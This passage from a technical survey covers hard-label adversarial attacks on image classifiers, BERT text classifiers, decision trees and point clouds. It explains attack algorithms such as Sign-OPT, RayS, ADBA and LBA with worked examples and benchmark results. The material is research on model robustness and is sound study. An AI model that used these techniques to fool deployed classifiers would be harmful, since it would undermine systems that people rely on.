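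Cheng and his co-authors prove that the number of rounds needed to bring the gradient's average squared length down to $\delta^2$ grows no faster than $n/\delta^2$. The proof assumes that the measurements are accurate and that the gradient changes smoothly as the ray turns. Even a flat boundary violates the second assumption for rays almost parallel to it, because $g$ grows without limit there. A small gradient guarantees only that small turns no longer help much, so a much shorter ray may exist elsewhere.

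They compared Opt with the Boundary Attack in untargeted attacks on 100 images per dataset. The table gives mean ℓ2 distances, with the mean number of queries in brackets.

| Dataset | Boundary Attack | Opt | Carlini–Wagner (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.12 (60,293) | 1.05 (51,683) | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.158 (123,879) | 0.163 (77,327) | 0.101 |
| ImageNet | 5.98 (123,407) | 4.71 (127,086) | 1.94 |

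Opt does better here, but Chen and colleagues later found the opposite on ImageNet, with a median distance of 2.71 for the Boundary Attack and 5.26 for Opt after 20,000 queries. The disagreement may come partly from comparing means with medians. The Boundary Attack's settings probably matter too, because its results differ so much between the two papers. In targeted attacks, Opt was clearly better on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the two were close at about 60,000 queries, and Opt ended slightly worse.

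### Asking only whether the distance rises

Sign-OPT, Opt's successor, makes one query on each turned ray, at the old distance, to find out whether $g$ has risen or fallen without measuring the new distance. It then adds the random vectors along which $g$ rose, subtracts those along which it fell, and turns the ray away from the resulting vector $v$.

With 200 random vectors on CIFAR-10, the expected cosine between $v$ and the true gradient is 0.20. Exact measurements along the same vectors would raise it only to 0.25, but would take at least 2,400 queries. In the flat example, the best turn reduces the distance from 2 to about 0.90 after Sign-OPT's 200 queries, and to 1.56 after Opt's 240.

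Sign-OPT has much in common with HopSkipJumpAttack. All its test points lie at distance $g(\theta)$ from the original, close to the current boundary point, so each query tests a small random step sideways. Both attacks add up random steps according to the labels they produce, and in the flat model their estimates are equally accurate. They differ mainly in what they do next. HopSkipJumpAttack jumps away from the boundary and searches back towards the original, while Sign-OPT turns the ray.

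### Adding momentum

Sign-OPT discards each slope estimate after one turn of the ray. ARS-OPT, the surrogate-free version of PARS-OPT by Xu and colleagues, also uses momentum from past estimates to choose where to measure the slope next.

The estimate starts with Sign-OPT's sum, scaled to length one and written $\bar v$. ARS-OPT measures the slope of $g$ along $\bar v$ and forms two vectors:

$$s_1 = (\nabla g\cdot \bar v)\,\bar v, \qquad s_2 = \frac{s_1}{p}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\frac{2}{\pi}(q-1)+1\Big)$$

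Here $p$ is the expected squared cosine between $\bar v$ and the true gradient. The attack uses $s_1$ to update the direction, but on average $s_1$ is only $p$ times the gradient, so the attack divides it by $p$ before updating the momentum vector. With 200 random vectors, this correction multiplies $s_1$ by 24 on CIFAR-10 and by about 2,100 on 299×299-pixel ImageNet pictures.

The $1/T^2$ convergence rate doesn't carry over to real attacks, because real ray distances aren't convex, and the guarantee would be weak at normal budgets even if they were. If the theorem's free constant $\gamma_0$ equals its smoothness constant, the bound on the remaining gap to the best distance after $T$ rounds has the form

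$$\text{gap} \leq \frac{C}{(1 + pT/2)^2}$$

where $C$ depends on the start. A run of 10,000 queries allows at most 50 rounds with 200 random vectors each. By then the denominator has grown from 1 to about 4.2 on CIFAR-10, but only to 1.02 on a 299 by 299 picture. Whether momentum helps on ImageNet is therefore a question for experiments.

Xu and his co-authors tested ARS-OPT on 1,000 ImageNet pictures against two networks. The table gives mean ℓ2 distances after 2,000 and 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks, and after 2,000 and 20,000 for targeted ones. The last three attacks draw their random vectors from a smaller space than that of the full picture.

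| Attack | Inception-v4, untargeted | Swin, untargeted | Inception-v4, targeted | Swin, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 44.53 / 11.65 | 45.86 / 10.64 | 79.00 / 19.52 | 50.96 / 12.75 |
| Tangent | 42.23 / 11.69 | 46.73 / 10.51 | 61.99 / 17.32 | 40.72 / 12.89 |
| SurFree | 38.48 / 13.82 | 34.28 / 13.06 | 74.89 / 23.15 | 61.31 / 18.73 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.23 / 8.79 | 53.40 / 9.90 | 65.20 / 16.28 | 44.91 / 19.95 |
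| ARS-OPT | 46.60 / 9.30 | 41.91 / 7.21 | 65.53 / 12.69 | 38.85 / 6.96 |
| QEBA | 16.54 / 3.66 | 31.11 / 7.02 | 58.31 / 9.25 | 42.99 / 8.91 |
| CGBA-H | 15.12 / 4.10 | 29.24 / 7.81 | 56.32 / 11.56 | 37.81 / 10.83 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 25.02 / 3.92 | 23.04 / 3.99 | 59.15 / 7.38 | 34.77 / 3.79 |

Momentum doesn't always help. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, ARS-OPT was slightly behind Sign-OPT from 4,000 queries onwards. On Swin it was ahead throughout, and after 20,000 queries in targeted attacks its mean distance was about a third of Sign-OPT's. Xu and colleagues say that looking ahead keeps the attack out of local minima, which would matter most in targeted attacks. In untargeted attacks on CLIP, momentum raised the success rate at 10,000 queries from 19.4% to 30.7%.

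The size of the search space matters more than whether an attack moves a point or turns a ray. HopSkipJumpAttack and Sign-OPT have fairly similar results in untargeted attacks, as their equally accurate estimates would suggest. Searching a smaller space more than halves ARS-OPT's mean distance after 10,000 queries on Inception-v4. Among the attacks that search a smaller space, QEBA and CGBA-H, which move a point, lead after 2,000 untargeted queries on Inception-v4, and ARS-OPT-S, which turns a ray, leads on Swin.

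### Four pixels by hand

RayS (2020) searches only among sign directions and doesn't estimate a slope. It flips the signs in part of the current direction and keeps the flip if the ray distance gets smaller. A linear model with four pixels is small enough to show every step.

Suppose the pixel weights are $a = (3, -1, 2, -2)$ and the label changes once the weighted sum of the pixel changes exceeds 1. Moving a distance $r$ along a sign direction $d$ changes the sum by $r\,(a\cdot d)$, so

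$$g(d) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{a\cdot d} & \text{if } a\cdot d > 0 \\[2ex] +\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

RayS starts with the all-ones direction. In the version that Yuan and colleagues describe, it first flips the whole direction, then each half, then each quarter. In this example, each quarter is a single pixel.

| Test | Direction | $a\cdot d$ | $g(d)$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
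| Start | (+, +, +, +) | 2 | 0.5 | starting distance |
| Flip everything | (−, −, −, −) | −2 | ∞ | reject |
| Flip first half | (−, −, +, +) | −2 | ∞ | reject |
| Flip second half | (+, +, −, −) | 2 | 0.5 | reject, no gain |
| Flip pixel 1 | (−, +, +, +) | −4 | ∞ | reject |
| Flip pixel 2 | (+, −, +, +) | 4 | 0.25 | keep |
| Flip pixel 3 | (+, −, −, +) | 0 | ∞ | reject |
| Flip pixel 4 | (+, −, +, −) | 8 | 0.125 | keep |

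The last direction is the best possible because each sign matches that of its weight, so all four changes increase the sum. The fast gradient sign method would give the same direction immediately because it uses the weights.

Flipping the second half gains nothing because its two pixels cancel out. Flipping pixel 4 raises the sum by 4, but flipping pixel 3 lowers it by 4. In a linear model, flipping a block $B$ changes the sum by

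$$-2\sum_{i\in B} a_i d_i$$

so a flip helps only if the wrong signs in the block outweigh the right ones. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* calls this effect gain cancellation.

Reversing the sign of every weight gives $a = (-3, 1, -2, 2)$. The all-ones direction now gives a sum of −2, so its ray never reaches the boundary and it fails as a starting direction. In this example the first flip solves the problem, because it reverses the whole direction, giving a sum of 2 and a ray distance of 0.5. A real classifier has many curved boundaries, so the opposite direction may fail too, especially when the attacker needs one particular label.

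### Flipping smaller and smaller blocks

In a linear model, a full pass of RayS always finds the best direction once it has a ray that reaches the boundary. The last stage tests each pixel value separately, and correcting a wrong sign always shortens the ray.

For real pictures, most query budgets run out long before that stage. The number of blocks doubles at each stage until each block holds one value, so a full pass tests 7,167 flips on CIFAR-10 and 412,671 on a 224 by 224 ImageNet picture. After 1,000 flips on ImageNet, the smallest blocks still contain 294 values, which is a little more than one row in one colour channel if the attack lists the picture row by row.

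RayS therefore relies on neighbouring pixels needing the same correction, and its coarse-to-fine order lets one early flip correct thousands of values. Yuan and colleagues tested how much this order matters by replacing GuidedRay's search with a simpler one, which flips a block of random position and length and keeps the flip if the distance falls. Both versions found their starting directions the same way. With the simpler search, the success rate of targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 dropped from 31.3% to 14.9% at 1,000 queries and from 81.0% to 69.5% at 5,000. On CIFAR-100, it dropped from 5.3% to 4.2% at 1,000 queries and from 30.4% to 23.2% at 5,000.

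The random search is a weak baseline because it draws block lengths uniformly from 1 to $n$. Only about one draw in a hundred gives a block shorter than 1% of the picture, so the attack rarely makes fine corrections. The test shows that the choice of block sizes matters, but it doesn't show that repeated halving is the best choice.

### Comparing two directions at one radius

When RayS finds a shorter ray, it runs a binary search to measure the new distance. In *ADBA*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) argue that this precision is wasteful early on, when the distances are still far above the permitted limit. To choose between two directions, an attacker only needs a radius at which one changes the label and the other doesn't.

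ADBA flips two neighbouring blocks separately, which gives two candidate directions. It queries both at the best radius so far. If neither changes the label, it keeps the old direction and moves on to the next pair, having used two queries. If only one changes the label, that one becomes the new direction. If both do, ADBA lowers the radius and tries both again. If both then fail, it raises the radius halfway back to the last one at which both succeeded.

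For example, suppose the current radius is 1 and the two candidate directions have ray distances of 0.6 and 0.8. Both succeed at a radius of 1 and fail at 0.5, but only the first succeeds at 0.75. ADBA has then picked the better direction with six queries and records 0.75 as its radius, without measuring the exact distance of 0.6.

Halving the radius is simple, but a variant called ADBA-md instead uses the median of the distribution of ray distances that Wang and his co-authors estimated. They report that it needs four queries on average to separate two directions, which matches a short calculation. If the two distances are independent draws from that distribution, each has an even chance of lying below the median, so the radius separates them half the time. If it doesn't, the attacker tries the median of the part of the distribution that contains both distances, and again has an even chance.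 This takes two rounds on average, with two queries in each. A radius within which only a quarter of directions reach the boundary would separate the pair 37.5% of the time.

On the four-pixel model, ADBA starts with the all-ones direction and a radius of 1. Only the second of the two half-flips changes the label, so ADBA accepts $(+,+,-,-)$. This direction is no better than the starting one, but it passes the test because ADBA's recorded radius of 1 is twice the real distance. Next, flipping pixel 2 succeeds, flipping pixel 1 fails, flipping pixel 3 succeeds, and flipping pixel 4 fails. ADBA has now reached the best direction, $(+,-,+,-)$, with only six queries.

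Its recorded radius is still 1, however, because the radius is lowered only when both candidates in a pair succeed, and no pair did. The attack would need a few more queries to find that 0.125 is enough. This should be less of a problem on real pictures, where many small flips leave a bright picture misclassified and both candidates often succeed. Wang and colleagues also considered checking each winner against the old direction, but found that this doubled the number of queries for very little improvement.

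RayS and ADBA use the same start and nearly the same blocks, so the difference in their results mostly shows the effect of comparisons that need fewer queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* tested both on 200 ImageNet pictures per network. The table gives success rates in percent for untargeted attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05.

| Attack | 100 queries | 500 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
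|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 25.0 | 70.5 | 89.5 | 97.5 |
| ADBA | 49.5 | 87.5 | 93.5 | 99.0 |

ADBA succeeds about as often as RayS but uses fewer queries. On an ImageNet network trained to resist attacks, it succeeded on 45.0% of pictures within 1,000 queries, compared with 44.5% for RayS, and its median successful attack took 58 queries instead of 91. On a resistant CIFAR-10 network, the success rates were 20.0% for ADBA and 20.5% for RayS. Comparisons that use fewer queries don't seem to help with the pictures on which RayS fails.

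### Keeping patches together

Halving can split the same-sign patches in DPAttack's starting direction, so part of a patch may end up in a block with pixels that need the opposite correction.

Reordering the four-pixel model's weights to $(3, -1, -2, 2)$ shows the problem. The two negative weights are now neighbours, but they lie in different halves. Flipping either half of the all-ones direction does not reduce the distance below 0.5, but flipping pixels 2 and 3 together reduces it to 0.125.

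DPAttack's refinement, called pattern-driven optimisation, tries to make such flips by treating each run of equal signs in the starting direction as one unit. It merges the units into larger groups, flips the largest groups first, and works down to single units. On ImageNet, a unit contains 7 to 25 values on average. The attack rarely splits a unit, and does so only on small images when it has run out of groups to flip.

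DPAttack compares directions in pairs as ADBA does, except when only one of the pair changes the label. In that case, ADBA accepts that direction immediately, while DPAttack first compares it with a successful direction stored from an earlier pair, so that a later direction doesn't replace a better earlier one.

#### What the theory supports

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* has two theorems supporting this search. Under the first, the expected share of signs that match the gradient is at least as high as with halving after any number of queries. The theorem assumes that neighbouring gradient signs form coherent blocks and that the starting direction is slightly better than chance, which isn't guaranteed if the start is drawn without knowing the gradient.

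The second theorem compares how many steps each search needs to recover the signs. Suppose the gradient's signs form $K$ coherent blocks $B_1, \dots, B_K$, and $\gamma_k$ of the start's units overlap block $B_k$. Up to constant factors, the theorem gives

$$T_{\text{halving}} \geq \sum_{k=1}^{K}\log_2\frac{n}{|B_k|}, \qquad T_{\text{pattern}} \leq \sum_{k=1}^{K}\gamma_k$$

The researchers then measured these quantities for the largest 2% of gradient values by magnitude. Blocks of equal sign averaged only about one value in convolutional networks and about two in vision transformers. Each term in the first sum is therefore 16 or 17 on ImageNet, while they estimated $\gamma_k$ at about 1.

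These measurements both support and weaken the argument. If the strongest gradient values change sign from one pixel to the next, they don't form the coherent blocks that the theorems assume. A unit of seven or more values will then often contain gradients of both signs, and flipping it causes the same cancellation that the method is meant to avoid. A search that never splits its units can't correct those signs one by one. Also, 2% of an ImageNet picture is about 3,000 values, so even one flip for each would exceed most budgets.

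The experimental evidence is better. Averaged over 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the cosine similarity between the direction and the sign of the true gradient rose faster with pattern-driven search than with halving from the same start. Pattern-driven search also had higher success rates from starts with patches. A likely reason is that an attack can succeed with many wrong signs, so it gains more from a good correction to a whole patch than from an exact correction to one pixel.

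### Comparing attacks built for different distances

The largest reported gap between sign-based attacks and the others comes from Yuan and colleagues' untargeted tests in 2026. The table gives success rates in percent after 1,000 and 5,000 queries, on 1,000 pictures per dataset. The ℓ∞ limit was 0.01 for the CIFAR datasets and 0.03 for ImageNet.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
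| Sign-OPT | 1.9 / 6.1 | 5.8 / 13.1 | 4.9 / 7.8 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 15.8 / 39.7 | 27.4 / 52.0 | 12.6 / 19.2 |
| Tangent | 14.9 / 39.6 | 26.9 / 51.8 | 11.7 / 18.3 |
| Bounce | 18.8 / 46.3 | 30.4 / 54.6 | 12.5 / 20.1 |
| RayS | 23.0 / 54.1 | 45.3 / 74.3 | 67.6 / 93.4 |
| GuidedRay | 28.5 / 56.6 | 49.5 / 75.8 | 67.6 / 93.9 |

On ImageNet, RayS succeeded more than five times as often as HopSkipJumpAttack after 1,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was about 1.5.

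RayS and GuidedRay minimise the ℓ∞ distance directly, while Sign-OPT in its usual form minimises the ℓ2 distance. HopSkipJumpAttack has a version for each distance, and Yuan and colleagues don't say which one they ran. In the ℓ2 tests by Xu and colleagues, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack did about equally well in untargeted attacks. In Yuan and colleagues' test, HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded eight times as often as Sign-OPT on CIFAR-10 after 1,000 queries, so Sign-OPT may have been minimising the wrong distance for that test.

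The four-pixel model shows how much the distance matters. With the original weights, the perturbation with the smallest ℓ2 length is

$$\frac{1}{18}\,(3, -1, 2, -2)$$

Its ℓ2 length is 0.236 and its largest change is 0.167. The best sign perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 0.25 and a largest change of 0.125. Only the sign perturbation succeeds under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.15, and only the other perturbation succeeds under an ℓ2 limit of 0.24.

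The effect can be much stronger on a real picture. In Chen and colleagues' ImageNet test, HopSkipJumpAttack's median ℓ2 distance after 1,000 untargeted queries was 9.75, a typical change of 0.025 to each of the 150,528 pixel values. If the changes followed a normal distribution, the largest would be about 4.5 times the typical one, or 0.11. That is nearly four times Yuan and colleagues' limit, even though the typical change is below it.

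The two attacks' results look much more similar when measured by ℓ2 distance. A sign perturbation of 0.03 has an ℓ2 length of at most 11.6 on a 224 by 224 picture, so at least 67.6% of RayS's attacks came within 11.6 after 1,000 queries. More than half of HopSkipJumpAttack's attacks also came within 11.6, since their median distance was 9.75. This is only a rough comparison because the networks and pictures differed, but it suggests that much of the gap between 67.6% and 12.6% comes from the choice of distance.

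HopSkipJumpAttack's median ℓ2 distance fell to 2.30 after 5,000 queries and 0.84 after 20,000. To stay within these distances, a sign perturbation could change each pixel value by at most 1.5 and 0.55 of the 255 steps, respectively.

HopSkipJumpAttack's low ImageNet rates at larger budgets are harder to explain. If the changes were normally distributed, a median ℓ2 distance of 2.30 would mean a largest change of about 0.027, so roughly half of its attacks should meet a limit of 0.03 after 5,000 queries, but Yuan and colleagues report 19.2%. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* used a looser limit of 0.05 and reports that the rate rose only from 20.5% after 1,000 queries to 21.0% after 5,000. A few pixels with unusually large changes or poorly chosen settings for HopSkipJumpAttack could keep the rates low. RayS's high success rates are good evidence that it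 is a strong ℓ∞ attack, but the size of its lead over HopSkipJumpAttack is much less certain.

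## Text, decision trees and point clouds

An attacker can change a pixel value by almost any amount, so image attacks can blend two pictures and take very short steps. Text attacks can do neither, because no word lies a tenth of the way from "highly" to "exceedingly". Decision trees usually take numerical inputs, but their scores change in jumps. A point cloud, which describes a solid object by points on its surface, has continuous coordinates, but its points have no set order, so it's unclear which point in one cloud to blend with which point in another.

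### Starting a text attack with synonyms

In *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020) replaced "highly" with "exceedingly" in the film review "Highly watchable stuff". This caused BERT, a language model trained here to classify reviews, to change the review's label from positive to negative.

In text, similarity in meaning takes the place of distance. If $w_i$ is the $i$-th word of the original text $x$, and $S(w_i)$ contains that word and its synonyms, the untargeted attack solves

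$$\max_{x'} \;\mathrm{Sim}(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq y, \quad w'_i \in S(w_i)$$

The attacker computes $\mathrm{Sim}$ by turning both texts into vectors with a separate network, called a sentence encoder, and taking the cosine of the angle between the vectors. This needs no queries to the attacked model. The synonyms for a word are up to 50 others with similar word vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and the same part of speech.

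To find a starting point, the attack picks 30% of the word positions at random and replaces those words one by one with random synonyms. It queries the model after each replacement and stops when the label changes.

A text attack may have no starting point to find. With 50 synonyms per word, a text with $m$ replaceable words has at most 51^m$ versions, and the model may label all of them correctly. An image attacker can add more noise or start from a picture of another class. A text attacker could also start from a text with another label, but it would say something different, and swapping in the original's words one at a time would mostly produce nonsense. Allowing any word as a replacement makes the label easier to change but ends up changing more of the text. On Yelp restaurant and business reviews, the attack by Maheshwary et al. ended with 15.3% of the words changed when it could use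 random words and 6.7% when it used synonyms.

In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) started five hard-label attacks the same way, by replacing words with random synonyms. All five had identical success rates, because an attack succeeds as soon as it has a starting point, and refinement only improves the text. On AG News, a set of news items in four topics, the rate was 78.0% with 100 queries and 87.7% with 300. So finding a starting point took between 100 and 300 queries for about one text in ten, and 300 queries weren't enough for another one in eight.

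The random start is still fast compared with some attacks that use the model's scores. Within 50 queries, it succeeded on 90.7% of texts in MR, a set of one-sentence film reviews, while TextFooler, one of these score-based attacks, succeeded on 13.7%. TextFooler first deletes each word in turn to measure its importance, which uses about 20 of the 50 queries on an average review.

### Restoring words instead of searching a line

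A starting text with $k$ replaced words can be mixed with the original in $2^k$ ways, since each position can hold either word. These mixtures don't form a single line to search along. If the attacker restores the original words in a fixed order, binary search can find where the label changes in about six queries for 43 words. But another order might keep the wrong label with far fewer replacements, and there is no obvious way to choose one. Averaging word vectors doesn't help either, because the average rarely corresponds to an actual word.

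Maheshwary and his co-authors instead try restoring each replaced word separately. They rank the restorations that keep the wrong label by how similar the resulting text is to the original, then apply them in that order until the next one would bring back the correct label. This takes at most $2k$ queries.

A genetic search then improves the remaining replacements. To mutate a text, the search first tries restoring one replaced word. If that brings back the correct label, it tries every synonym for that word and keeps the one that makes the text most similar to the original while still producing a wrong label. It combines two texts by taking each word at random from one or the other, favouring texts closer in meaning to the original. As in the evolutionary attacks on images, the search uses the label only to decide which candidates to keep.

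The table shows the percentage of words changed after each stage in attacks on BERT. IMDB contains long film reviews. SNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the classifier decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

| Stage | IMDB | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 20.1 | 24.3 | 34.6 |
| After restoring words | 6.0 | 9.7 | 21.0 |
| After the genetic search | 3.1 | 6.7 | 16.7 |

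For an average IMDB review of 215 words, this means about 43 changed words at the start, 13 after restoration and 7 at the end. Restoration reverses most of the changes and uses few queries. The genetic search uses many more, since one mutation can take 51 queries. With 13 replaced words, creating the first set of candidates can take 663.

### Searching with word vectors

Later attacks use word vectors to avoid testing every synonym. *HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two of them. TextHoaxer represents the changes as a matrix of shifts in word vectors, which it optimises for similar meaning, small shifts and few changed words. LeapAttack switches between word vectors and words, and estimates a gradient from random samples. Both attacks have to turn a continuous direction back into words, and there may be no suitable word in that direction.

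HQA-Attack starts by replacing words with random synonyms, then restores the original words more carefully. After each restoration, it recalculates which remaining word to restore to bring the text closest to the original, and it stops when restoring any single word would bring back the correct label. This takes up to $k(k+1)/2$ queries for $k$ replaced words, or 946 for 43 words.

For each word it can't restore, HQA-Attack tests five random synonyms and keeps the best one that preserves the wrong label. Call this word $\bar w$ and its vector $v_{\bar w}$. The attack then draws five synonyms of $\bar w$, with vectors $v_j$, and computes the direction

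$$u = \sum_{j=1}^{5} \frac{s_j - \bar s}{\sum_l |s_l - \bar s|}\,(v_j - v_{\bar w})$$

Here $s_j$ is the similarity of the whole text to the original when it contains synonym $j$, and $\bar s$ is its similarity when it contains $\bar w$ instead. The attack looks for a synonym in the direction $u$ that keeps the wrong label.

Computing $u$ takes no queries. HQA-Attack estimates which direction brings the text closer in meaning to the original, and it uses labels only to reject candidates. HopSkipJumpAttack, by contrast, needs labels to estimate the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary.

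Tests on WordCNN, a convolutional text classifier, suggest that restoration matters more than the direction. On AG News, the random start changed 43.5% of the words. Restoration with randomly chosen replacements reduced this to 11.3%, and the full method to 8.8%. On IMDB, the figures were 31.0%, 3.9% and 3.3%.

The choice of replacement words can affect a text's meaning more than it affects how many words are changed. On SNLI, with 1,000 queries, HQA-Attack changed 16.0% of the words and had a similarity score of 0.54, while TextHoaxer changed 16.6% and had a score of 0.39.

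### Sampling with a small budget

LBA also starts with random synonyms and restores some words, but then samples new texts instead of improving one word after another. At each step, it picks a position that the start had changed and proposes a random synonym there. It accepts the proposed text $x'$ in place of the current text $x^*$ with a probability based on

$$\alpha = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\pi(x')\,g(x^* \mid x')}{\pi(x^*)\,g(x' \mid x^*)}\right)$$

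The score $\pi$ is higher for fluent texts that stay close to the original and for changes at positions that have often appeared in successful attacks. LBA queries the model only after accepting a proposal. If the accepted text gets a wrong label, LBA tries to restore more of the original words.

The formula comes from Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard way to draw samples from a complicated distribution. In that method, $g$ is the probability of proposing one text from the other. LBA proposes words at random but computes $g$ from similarity in meaning, and $\pi$ changes during the attack. The usual convergence guarantee therefore doesn't apply, and the evidence for LBA is experimental.

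The table shows the percentage of words changed in Guo and colleagues' attacks on BERT at the smallest and largest of their three query budgets. The budgets include the queries used to find a starting point.

| Attack | MR, 50 / 150 queries | AG News, 100 / 300 | Yelp, 200 / 600 | IMDB, 400 / 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 31.0 / 24.1 | 39.3 / 29.0 | 34.2 / 20.2 | 22.9 / 18.8 |
| TextHoaxer | 21.6 / 15.8 | 25.4 / 17.7 | 17.2 / 11.3 | 14.1 / 8.8 |
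| LeapAttack | 23.6 / 14.7 | 31.8 / 15.8 | 23.0 / 12.6 | 19.9 / 9.3 |
| HQA-Attack | 25.2 / 14.4 | 33.7 / 14.9 | 23.7 / 12.9 | 17.9 / 10.1 |
| LBA | 14.0 / 12.1 | 14.3 / 12.7 | 8.2 / 6.6 | 4.2 / 3.7 |
| Success rate, all five | 90.7 / 94.6 | 78.0 / 87.7 | 97.1 / 99.6 | 87.3 / 93.3 |

With the smallest query budgets, LBA changed about half as many words as TextHoaxer, the next best attack. LBA's lead on short texts nearly disappeared with more queries. At 150 queries on MR, LBA and HQA-Attack both had a similarity score of 0.87.

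The IMDB result is less certain. In this test, HQA-Attack changed 10.1% of the words with 1,000 queries, but its own paper reports 3.6% for BERT with the same number of queries, about the same as LBA. The two papers used BERT models from different sources, and they may have counted the queries used to find the starting point differently.

LBA changes only positions that already differ from the original in its starting text, so it can't find a better text that requires changing other positions. *LimeAttack* (2023) argues that the starting point limits the success rate and quality of such two-stage attacks, and instead builds its adversarial text directly from the original.

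#### When the new label is right

A small ℓ2 distance usually means that two images look the same to a person, but two texts with a high similarity score can still differ in meaning. In one example from Maheshwary et al., the first sentence says that larger ski resorts are 90 minutes away. The attack changed "ski resorts" to "skating resorts" in the second sentence, and BERT no longer classified the second sentence as implied by the first. The new classification was correct, but the attack still counts as a success.

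Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to label 50 adversarial texts from each attack. For LBA, the volunteers chose the original label for 90.6% of the IMDB texts but only 70.4% of the MR texts. GPT-4o gave the original label to 91.5% of unaltered MR reviews and 66.2% of the versions altered by LBA. Many successful attacks on short reviews may therefore have changed the meaning, so the attacks' success rates probably overstate how often the classifier was wrong.

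### Decision trees

A decision tree sorts an input by checking individual values against thresholds, such as whether one pixel is brighter than 0.5. Gradient-boosted trees add up the outputs of many trees. The score stays constant until a value crosses a threshold, then jumps. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so even with full access to the model, the fast gradient sign method can't use it to find a direction in which to change the input.

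Losing the scores therefore matters less than it does with a neural network. It still matters somewhat, because a score can show that a value has crossed a threshold even when the label has not yet changed.

The ray distance $g$ can change smoothly even though the score doesn't. Suppose the label changes when the value $x_i$ rises above a threshold $\tau$. For a ray with $\theta_i > 0$,

$$g(\theta) = \frac{\tau - x_i}{\theta_i}$$

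With $x_i = 0.3$ and $\tau = 0.5$, increasing $\theta_i$ from 0.10 to 0.11 reduces the distance from 2.00 to 1.82, as it did for the flat boundary of a neural network. Cheng and colleagues plotted $g$ for a small tree model with two inputs and found it continuous. In other models, $g$ can jump if a small change in direction makes the ray miss the corner of an adversarial region.

The slope of $g$ also changes abruptly where two thresholds meet, which violates the smoothness assumption in their main theorem. For a ray distance that has such corners but no jumps, they give a weaker bound, in which the number of rounds grows as $n^2/\delta^3$ instead of $n/\delta^2$.

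The ray-distance attack Opt ran on trees without modification. The table gives the mean ℓ2 distance in untargeted attacks on two gradient-boosted models, with the mean number of queries in brackets. HIGGS is a two-class dataset from particle physics.

| Stage of the attack | HIGGS | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.346 (4,229) | 0.611 (5,125) |
| Middle | 0.218 (11,139) | 0.558 (11,858) |
| Late | 0.170 (29,598) | 0.551 (32,230) |

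Cheng and his co-authors describe this as success within 30,000 queries, although the last MNIST result took slightly more. On MNIST, the final 20,000 queries reduced the distance by only about 1%. The tree model was also easier to attack than their neural network, for which Opt still had a mean distance of 1.19 after 22,940 queries. The trees were nearly as accurate as the network, classifying 98.1% of test digits correctly compared with 99.5%.

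Opt was the only attack tested on the trees, so the experiment shows that it works there but not whether it is the best choice. The result also depends on the inputs being numerical. Categorical inputs, such as a person's occupation, would bring back the problem of having no intermediate values.

### Point clouds

Averaging two pictures pixel by pixel gives a double exposure in which both may still be visible. Averaging the point clouds of a chair and a lamp point by point can give a scattered cloud that resembles neither, because the tenth point in one has no connection with the tenth point in the other.

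Liu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Black-Box Attacks on 3D Point Clouds*, avoid this by blending patterns of shape. They link each point to its ten nearest neighbours and apply a graph Fourier transform, which describes the points' coordinates as a sum of patterns across these links. Low-frequency patterns give the basic shape and high-frequency ones give fine detail. For the low frequencies, the blend is

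$$\hat x_{\text{low}} = \alpha_{\text{low}}\,\hat x^{\text{source}}_{\text{low}} + (1-\alpha_{\text{low}})\,\hat x^{\text{target}}_{\text{low}}$$

The high frequencies have their own weight, $\alpha_{\text{high}}$. Reversing the transform gives a new point cloud. The method builds on *3DHacker* (2023), which used fixed weights.

The attack blends the original shape with several shapes of the target class. To choose the blending weights, the attacker trains a small network to distinguish real shapes from blended ones, then adjusts the weights until the network classifies the blends as real. This step takes no queries to the attacked model, but it requires a collection of suitable shapes. The attack then discards blends that lack the target label or have stray points, and keeps the one closest to the original.

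A binary search then moves this blend towards the original in ordinary coordinates. Point-by-point averaging probably works here because the blend already resembles the original, so corresponding points lie close together.

The attack refines the shape by estimating the direction of the boundary from the labels of noisy copies, then searching along a semicircle, as CGBA does for images. When moving the points no longer helps, it adjusts the shape's frequency patterns in the same way, because a shape stuck in a local minimum in one description may still be improved in the other.

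Liu and colleagues tested targeted attacks on 250 objects with 1,024 points each. On PointNet, a standard point-cloud classifier, finding a starting point took an average of 124 queries and refining it took 2,281. The listed settings allow 100 rounds, with $30\sqrt{t}$ queries to estimate the direction in round $t$. Running all 100 would take about 20,000 queries, so most runs must have stopped after roughly 20 rounds.

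They also compared starts while keeping the refinement the same:

| Start | Success rate | Final ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Blended frequencies | 100% | 0.81 |
| Blended coordinates | 82.4% | 1.84 |
| Random noise | 86.1% | 1.64 |

Blending coordinates did no better than adding noise. Noise worked surprisingly often for a targeted attack, given that it rarely produces a chosen label on images. The weights also matter, and with random weights the attack succeeded on 86.4% of shapes and used an average of 10,540 queries.

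This label-only attack changed the point cloud less than SI-Adv, which uses the model's scores, by one measure and more by another. Its Hausdorff distance, defined here as the largest squared distance from any adversarial point to the nearest original point, was 0.0123, compared with 0.0431 for SI-Adv. Its average squared distance was 0.0011, compared with 0.0003 for SI-Adv. The measures disagree because the label-only attack moved many points a little, while SI-Adv left a few much further out of place.

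### What carries over from images

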